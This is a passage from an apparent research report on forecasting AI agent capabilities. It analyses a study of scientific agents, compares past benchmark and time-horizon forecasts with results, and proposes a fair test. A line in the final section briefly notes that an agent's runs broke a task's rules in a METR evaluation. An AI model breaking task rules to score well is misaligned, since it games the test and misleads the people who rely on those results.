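Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026) tested the parts separately in *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*. They ran agents more than 25,000 times in eight scientific fields. In some fields, such as molecular simulation, the agent had to carry out a known procedure, while in others it had to form and test hypotheses, for example to identify the ions dissolved in a sample. They combined three language models (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the open model GPT-OSS) with two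 scaffolds, the software that passes a model's tool calls to the tools and returns the results.

The models also answered short diagnostic questions, some about knowledge of the field and others about the reasoning it requires. The researchers used item response theory to turn the answers into separate ability scores for each model in each field. They used these scores, together with the task, the scaffold and a measure of verbosity, to predict whether an agent would succeed. They compared eight versions of the prediction model and kept the one that best predicted data not used to fit it.

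Reasoning ability accounted for 41.4% of the variation that the model explained. The field and breadth of the task accounted for 30.1%, the scaffold for 1.5% and verbosity for 0.1%. All other terms together accounted for about 27%, so knowledge accounted for at most that much. The result supports the basic idea of forecasting by dimension, because scores from short questions helped predict success at long tasks.

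But three models are too few to isolate the effect of reasoning. If the model with the best reasoning also recovers best from errors, an analysis that includes only reasoning will attribute the effects of both to reasoning. The paper's summary attributes the 41.4% to the choice of base model, while its main text attributes it to reasoning ability. The percentages are also shares of the explained variation, so they don't show how much variation the analysis left unexplained.

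The tiny share for scaffolds also calls for caution, because both scaffolds were general-purpose designs that did much the same job. Swapping one for the other made little difference, but that leaves open how much a scaffold built for chemistry might add. On SWE-bench Verified, heavy tuning of the set-up nearly doubled one model's score.

Some failures clearly came from missing parts. Two of the three models lacked the knowledge to plan how to synthesise a molecule or to work out a molecule's structure from its spectra. The researchers also split each task into subtasks. Success rates were highest for retrieving information, lower for carrying out procedures and reasoning, and lowest for checking results. An agent that is poor at checking results will do badly on a whole task that depends on those checks, even if it combines the other parts perfectly.

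The researchers scored subtasks by whether an agent succeeded at least once in five attempts, which can overstate how likely it is to succeed in a single run. An agent with a 40% chance of success per attempt succeeds at least once in five 92% of the time. If a task has three such subtasks, a forecaster might multiply the 92% figures and expect 78% success on the whole task. In a single run, the agent would complete all three only 6% of the time if failures were independent. Its unreliability on each subtask would then look like a serious problem with combining them.

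### Evidence that agents gather and don't use

The transcripts contain better candidates for a true failure to combine the parts of a job. In 68% of them, an agent got a result and continued without taking it into account, so it did one part of the job without connecting it to the next. In 71%, the agent never updated a belief, and it used several independent tests to check one hypothesis in only 7%.

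However, agents didn't always do worse in fields where they ignored evidence more often. They ignored it in 82% of transcripts from the procedural fields, where they did best, and in 60% from the fields that required hypotheses, where they did worst. Ignoring a result probably does little harm when the steps are fixed in advance. A forecaster who gave these lapses the same weight in every field would predict the most failures in the procedural fields, where agents failed least. The labels could also contain errors, since Claude Sonnet 4.5 assigned them and was one of the models tested.

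The researchers then supplied some of the parts themselves, giving agents the opening steps of earlier successful runs to continue from. In a procedural field such as predicting the properties of materials with machine learning, one or two steps were enough to improve results. In synthesis planning, work on spectra and ion identification, agents improved only when they received all but the last step or two.

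So a bad start doesn't fully explain the failures in the harder fields. But the experiment can't distinguish an agent that fails to connect its findings from one that is weak at some later step. A team could test this by giving the agent all the evidence from a failed run in a single prompt and asking only for the conclusion. If the agent answers correctly, it had the ability but didn't use it during the run. Otherwise it lacks a component ability, and the trend in scores on that ability might predict when the whole task becomes feasible. The newest of the three models dates from September 2025, so the balance between these two kinds of failure may be different for agents in late 2026.

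### Consistency across repeated runs

An agent's average success rate doesn't show whether it can repeat a success. Two agents can each complete half of their runs and still be very different to work with.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Pattern | Always solves half the tasks, never the rest | Solves every task half the time |
| Average success | 50% | 50% |
| Solves a task at least once in four runs | 50% | 94% |
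| Solves a task in all four runs | 50% | 6% |

Agent A's failures suggest that it lacks abilities some tasks need. Agent B has every ability it needs but uses them unreliably, so only Agent B would gain from retries.

The scientific agents were more like Agent B on the two hardest kinds of problem, spectra and ion identification. Their chance of succeeding on every attempt fell below 5% by the fourth to sixth attempt, so there were almost no tasks they could solve every time. METR's repeated runs were more like Agent A's, since most sets of runs either all succeeded or all failed. The two studies used different tasks and models, so neither pattern is likely to hold for agents in general. A company deciding whether to pay for retries would need to test agents repeatedly on its own tasks.

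Ríos-García and colleagues did not follow successive releases, so their results give no trend for consistency. Such a trend could mislead a forecaster anyway. If attempts are independent and every task is equally hard, raising average success from 50% to 70% raises the chance of four successes in a row from 6% to 24%. Raising it from 70% to 90% takes that chance to 66%. Consistency would seem to improve more slowly than average success at first and then faster, even though average success rose by 20 points each time. A team can check whether consistency is improving separately from average success by comparing, for each release, the observed rate of repeated success with the rate expected from average success alone.

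## How accurate have forecasts of agent capability been?

People who forecast benchmark scores for the end of 2025 were fairly accurate overall. Their forecasts for 2026 have mostly been too low so far, although a year-end forecast can't be shown to be too high until the year is over. Almost all of these forecasts concern a single benchmark or an overall measure such as the time horizon, so they only indirectly test forecasting from separate capability dimensions.

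### Benchmark scores at the end of 2025

In February 2025, Apollo Research (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) forecast agents' scores for January 2026, both with a simple set-up and with the best published one. Around the same time, 421 people, most of them early in their careers, answered the AI Digest's forecasting survey. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares the survey's median forecasts with the best results at the end of 2025.

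| Benchmark | Starting score | Pimpale, simple set-up | Pimpale, best set-up | Survey median | Best result, end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 72% | 54% | 87% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 35% | 55% | 66% | 62% | 82% |
| RE-Bench | 0.61 | 0.73 | – | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | – | – | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 24% | – | – | 40% | 40.7% |

On RE-Bench, the code an agent starts with scores 0, and matching human experts scores 1. OSWorld tests simple computer tasks, such as adding page numbers to a document. The starting scores include results from OpenAI's o3, which some respondents hadn't seen when they answered.

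The best results should be compared with Pimpale and colleagues' forecasts for the best set-up. Those forecasts were 6 points too high on SWE-bench Verified and 16 points too low on Cybench. Pimpale and colleagues also forecast that the best agents would reach 90% on SWE-bench Verified around March 2026 and on Cybench around December 2026. At the rates of improvement these dates imply, agents were about three months behind the forecast on SWE-bench Verified and six months ahead on Cybench.

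Both forecasts used the same trend in Elo ratings. If only that trend had been wrong, both forecasts would have been too high or both too low. At least one of the assumed links between a model's rating and its benchmark score must therefore have been wrong as well.

Faulty problems may explain some of the error on SWE-bench Verified. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems, chosen because models often failed them. At least 59.4% of those audited, or about 16% of the benchmark, had tests that reject correct solutions. If no model could pass any of these, the highest possible score would be about 84%. The true limit is probably somewhat higher, because Epoch AI found that at least one model had solved 87% of the problems. Before the audit, Epoch AI doubted that faulty problems limited scores to about 80%, but it relied on estimates that only 5 to 10%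 of problems were faulty.

The forecasts for a simple set-up are harder to check because companies usually publish results from a better one. *AI in 2025*, from the research organisation FAR.AI, reports that Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 both scored 74% on SWE-bench in late 2025. If those runs used a set-up as simple as Pimpale's, the 54% forecast was 20 points too low. The gap between simple and tuned set-ups would also have shrunk from 29 points in the 2024 results to about 7, whereas the forecasts had it growing to 33. Newer models may be able to do some of the work that an elaborate set-up used to do, such as planning a repair and checking it.

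On RE-Bench, the forecast of 0.73 assumed little elicitation, while the best result, 1.13, came from Gemini 3 Pro on only five of the seven tasks. Some of the gap may therefore reflect the set-up or the choice of tasks. Pimpale and colleagues expected agents to match the experts around December 2026, with a 95% interval from August 2025 to May 2033. Agents did so on these five tasks about a year early. That date is inside the interval, but the interval spans nearly eight years, so this is only weak evidence that the forecast was accurate.

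Across the four benchmarks scored in percentages, the survey's median forecasts missed by an average of 10 points. A forecaster who assumed no change would have missed by 30 points. The biggest miss was on Cybench, where some respondents thought companies would avoid publishing high scores that suggested their models were good at cyberattacks.

The FrontierMath forecast was nearly perfect partly by luck, because it combined two groups whose errors offset each other. The median forecast among people who answered before o3's results were released was about 30% below the eventual score, and the median among those who answered afterwards was about 10% too high.

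Respondents could also give ranges that they were 80% sure would contain the result. On average across the five benchmarks, 81% of these ranges did. This close match is only limited evidence of good calibration, because everyone was forecasting the same five results and a surprise on one benchmark could have changed the average a lot.

Some forecasts overestimated progress. *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by the middle of that year. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) reports that the best score was 74.5%. Lifland and Kokotajlo, who both worked on the scenario, estimated that progress on its measurable predictions had run at about 65% of the expected pace, and raised their estimate to about 75% in July 2026. At 75%, progress that the scenario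 expected in twelve months takes sixteen.

### The seven-month doubling

In March 2025, METR reported that time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The table starts from the 40-minute horizon of OpenAI's o1 in December 2024 and projects it forward at two rates, doubling every seven months and doubling every four months.

| Model | Release | Seven-month doubling | Four-month doubling | Measured 50% horizon |
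|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 1.5 hours | 2.7 hours | about 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 2.0 hours | 4.5 hours | 4.8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 2.7 hours | 7.5 hours | about 12 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 5.3 hours | 25 hours | about a work week |

The measured values for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.6 come from Lee, and the value for Opus 4.5 comes from The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. The value for GPT-6 Astra is the least certain because it comes from Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026), which cites a report by The Information on METR's November update.

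The seven-month trend underpredicted every model, and by September 2026 its forecast was too low by a factor of seven or eight. METR's change of tasks in January 2026 explains little of this error. When METR re-estimated 14 models on the new tasks, the values generally fell within the old intervals (*Time Horizon 1.1*, 2026).

METR's original report already noted that horizons might have doubled faster since 2024, every three to five months, according to the blog post *METR time horizons now 10x year*. A forecast using that pace would have been much more accurate, but the pace was estimated from only six models, while the longer, slower trend had held for years. Forecasters in March 2025 should probably have published both forecasts and said which results would decide between them. The plateau that Ge and colleagues thought possible was less accurate than either forecast, because horizons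 soon passed its ceiling.

A forecast can also be right at one success rate and wrong at another. Opus 4.5 had a record time horizon at 50% success, but its 80% horizon was 27 minutes, about the same as older models'. Marcus argues in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that 50% is a low bar and that METR's tasks still had plenty of room to measure progress at 80% or 95%. Lifland and Kokotajlo checked the 80% horizon against their forecast in *AI 2027* and found that it had grown at 1.04 times the pace they had intended to predict, but 0.66 times the pace they had published, because their graph contained an error.

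### Ajeya Cotra's forecast for 2026

On 14 January 2026, Cotra forecast a 50% time horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year. The best model then had a horizon of about five hours, and the trend since 2019 implied a little under 20 hours by December. She added a few hours because progress might have sped up. She gave a 20% chance to a horizon under about 15 hours and 20% to one over about 40.

By 5 March, she thought this was much too low. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* explains why. METR had estimated 12 hours for Opus 4.6, which came out only two and a half months after the previous leader. The estimate was so uncertain that she didn't take the number literally. She was more impressed that the model had solved 14 of the 19 tasks longer than eight hours at least once, and four of them reliably. With ten months left, she no longer found it plausible that agents would still fail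 half of all 24-hour tasks in December, and she raised her guess to over 100 hours.

If a work week means 40 hours, GPT-6 Astra had reached the top of her January range by September. The Information's report gives a doubling time of about 3.6 months. At that pace, the best horizon would be about 85 hours at the end of December, 3.5 times her January forecast and slightly below her March guess. This assumes that a company releases a better model by then and that METR can measure it.

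Other forecasts are harder to score. Cotra also predicted that AI wouldn't get a paper into a top mathematics journal in 2026. In *Hurtling through 2026*, she writes that she thought this forecast had clearly failed, but found the case more ambiguous on closer inspection.

### Experts, superforecasters and company leaders

The Forecasting Research Institute runs a panel called LEAP that asks experts, superforecasters (people with very good records at predicting world events) and members of the public for forecasts about AI. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026) compares the panel's forecasts with what happened. He joined the panel in August 2025 and scores his own forecasts too.

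| Question about the end of 2026 | Typical forecast | Todd's forecast | Result so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score | below 32% | 32% | 40% by end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro score (competitive programming) | below 23% | 23% | 53% by end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon | 3 hours | 6 hours | 3 hours by April 2026 |

Two of these results agree with other sources. Epoch AI gives 40.7% for FrontierMath at the end of 2025, and Naam reports an 80% horizon of about four hours for Claude Mythos Preview.

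Todd concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, and that AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. He thinks company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and that what they expected within six months usually took six to eighteen.

Todd gives two reasons for his errors. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster trend since 2024 would last, so he often chose a number halfway between the old and new trends. He also didn't fully appreciate that a rise from 2% to 4% is about as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%. On the log-odds scale, these gains are 0.7 and 0.8, while a rise from 10% to 12% is 0.2.

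The biggest error was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median respondent thought AI wouldn't solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, until about 2054. OpenAI claimed to have solved one in September 2026. Mathematicians may need years to confirm the proof, but Todd says AI had solved hundreds of less famous open problems by October. Forecasters had almost no past successes on open problems to extrapolate from, and the same is true of tasks on which agents score zero.

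However, the record probably exaggerates how much forecasters underestimate AI. Someone scoring a December 2026 forecast in October can already tell if it was too low, but must wait until December to tell if it was too high. Todd, for example, thinks his forecast for AI companies' revenue may turn out to be too high. The errors are also related, because a single speed-up in AI progress would make forecasts of mathematics, programming and time horizons all too low. They are therefore much weaker evidence of a lasting bias than the same number of independent errors would be.

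Forecasts also depend on who makes them. The AI Digest's respondents, who mostly expected very rapid progress, predicted a score of 40% on FrontierMath by the end of 2025. Although Todd made his forecast after theirs, he predicted a lower score for the end of 2026.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that individual superforecasters and experts in the institute's 2022 tournament on existential risk failed to beat either a rule that assumed no change or one that extended the current trend. Many of the questions were about rare events or slow-moving quantities, which suits both rules. The no-change rule did badly on AI benchmarks in 2025, so extending the trend is the better standard for forecasts of agent capability to beat.

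### Is the time horizon a good measure to forecast?

Even an accurate forecast may not be useful if the measure it predicts means little. Witkin argues that METR's original time horizon provides almost no evidence about whether AI will replace workers, because the tasks are artificial and the human completion times come from too few people.

Witkin's argument about the tasks relies partly on METR's own analysis. METR's researchers took the tasks that take a person at least a minute and scored each one for 16 kinds of "messiness" that make real work harder. No model succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half. Witkin thinks this should have been METR's main result. He also looked for tasks that models might have seen in training. Of the 35 groups of tasks he could identify in the main part of METR's test, 11 had public solutions, and in another 10 the tasks themselves were public.

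The human times come mainly from people whom METR's staff knew professionally. METR used 286 successful attempts for 97 tasks, or about three per task. Witkin also objects that METR paid people by the hour, so they earned more if they worked slowly.

METR also paid bonuses for speed, which weakens the objection about pay. According to Witkin, the fastest person on a task received their hourly rate multiplied by the average time everyone took. For someone earning $80 an hour on a task that takes two hours on average, the bonus would be $160. Working an extra hour would earn them another $80, but they might lose the $160 bonus.

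The small sample is a problem for anyone who reads a horizon as the time a typical programmer would need. It matters less for the forecasts above, because the doubling time stays the same if all the times are off by the same factor. Training on public solutions is a stronger objection, since it could make the trend look faster if newer models had seen more of those solutions. Because the tasks are artificial, even a perfect forecast would be a limited guide to real work, and Naam's comparison with work inside AI companies suggests that this limit is severe.

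METR acknowledges much of this. Its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) notes that most of the original tasks took people eight hours or less, so measuring faster progress required much longer ones. David Rein of METR wrote of the estimate for Opus 4.6: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it."

### Forecasts of separate abilities

The closest case to a scored forecast of a single ability concerns reasoning without written steps. Most strong models write out their reasoning before they answer. *Think Fast* measured how long a task models could do without this, and extrapolated from results spanning 2019 to April 2026. Its median forecast was that the 50% horizon, the task length at which models succeed half the time, could exceed 7 minutes by 2028. It projected a horizon of about 30 minutes by the end of the decade.

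GPT-6 Astra surpassed the 2028 forecast within months. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* puts the model's time horizon without written reasoning (chain of thought, or CoT) between 8 minutes and an hour, and probably between 15 and 40 minutes. The range is wide because the model could do nearly all the tasks.

Astra's ordinary time horizon, by contrast, was roughly on trend. If horizons double every four months, they would grow from 12 hours for Opus 4.6 in February to 40 hours, or about a work week, in September. Reasoning without written steps therefore improved far more than forecast, while whole-task success apparently did not. A forecaster who treated that kind of reasoning as a main driver of whole-task success would have expected both to jump.

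The AI Digest survey gives a rough idea of whether people can predict which abilities will improve most. The table shows the survey's forecasts and results as gains in log-odds, which makes gains from different starting scores easier to compare.

| Benchmark | Forecast gain | Actual gain |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 1.1 | 0.5 |
| Cybench | 1.1 | 2.1 |
| OSWorld | 1.5 | 2.1 |
| FrontierMath | 0.7 | 0.8 |

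Respondents correctly expected OSWorld to improve more than FrontierMath, but they did not predict the large difference between the gains on Cybench and SWE-bench Verified. Their average error was 0.54, about a quarter less than the 0.74 it would have been if they had forecast their own average gain of 1.1 for every benchmark. This is mildly encouraging for forecasting by dimension, but there were only four benchmarks, faulty items held back scores on SWE-bench Verified, and OSWorld's maintainers changed most of its tasks during the year.

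Individual forecasters were also more accurate on some benchmarks than on others. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that Jonas Vollmer came 10th of 413 in the survey. He did well on Cybench, where progress was faster than most people expected, and worst on SWE-bench Verified, where he overestimated progress. His colleagues Thomas Larsen and Daniel Kokotajlo also did well on Cybench but overestimated progress on RE-Bench. A forecaster who expects fast progress on every benchmark will do well on those where it happens, even without knowing why they differ from the rest.

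### A fair test

To test forecasting by dimension, a team would have to predict a model's separate scores and its whole-task success before release, then compare the accuracy of those predictions with that of a direct extrapolation of whole-task success. Both methods should use the same past models and the same tasks, and the team should keep the tasks private so that developers can't train on them.

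Before the release, the team would publish:

- a prediction and a range for each ability, stated for several possible release dates
- the combination rule, with all its weights
- a predicted chance of success for each whole task
- the prompts, tools and computing budget for the agent
- the rules for scoring, including how to treat runs that break a task's rules

The last item can decide the result, as METR (2026) found with GPT-5.6 Sol.

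A standard way to score the predictions is the Brier score, the average of (predicted chance − result)², where the result is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. Lower is better. Suppose half the tasks contain conflicting information, and both methods predict 60% success overall:

| | Tasks without conflicts | Tasks with conflicts | All tasks | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct extrapolation | 60% | 60% | 60% | 0.24 |
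| Forecast by dimension | 85% | 35% | 60% | 0.20 |
| Actual success | 80% | 40% | 60% | – |

Both methods get the total exactly right, but the dimension-based forecast gets a better score because it predicts which tasks will fail. For a fair comparison, the team should also extrapolate success directly for tasks with and without conflicts separately. If that does as well as the dimension-based forecast, the forecaster needs to sort tasks by whether they contain conflicts but doesn't need to score abilities. The team should also include a forecast from an aggregate index, because indirect forecasts of that kind did best in Apollo Research's backtest.

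After the release, the team should put the agent's actual ability scores into the combination rule. Suppose it had predicted 95% for tool use, 90% for persistence and 60% for reconciling information, and multiplied them to forecast 51% success on whole tasks. The agent then succeeds on 50%, close to the forecast, but it scores 80% for reconciling information. With that score, and the other two as predicted, the rule gives 68%. The trend for reconciling information was too low and the rule overestimated success on whole tasks. These errors happened to cancel, but might not for the next model.

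One release isn't enough to show which method is better. Even if two methods were equally good, there would be about an 11% chance that one would beat the other in at least eight of ten independent releases. Successive models from one company aren't independent, because they share training methods and often the same weaknesses. The team would therefore learn more from ten releases by several companies over two or three years, especially if progress sped up or slowed down in that period.
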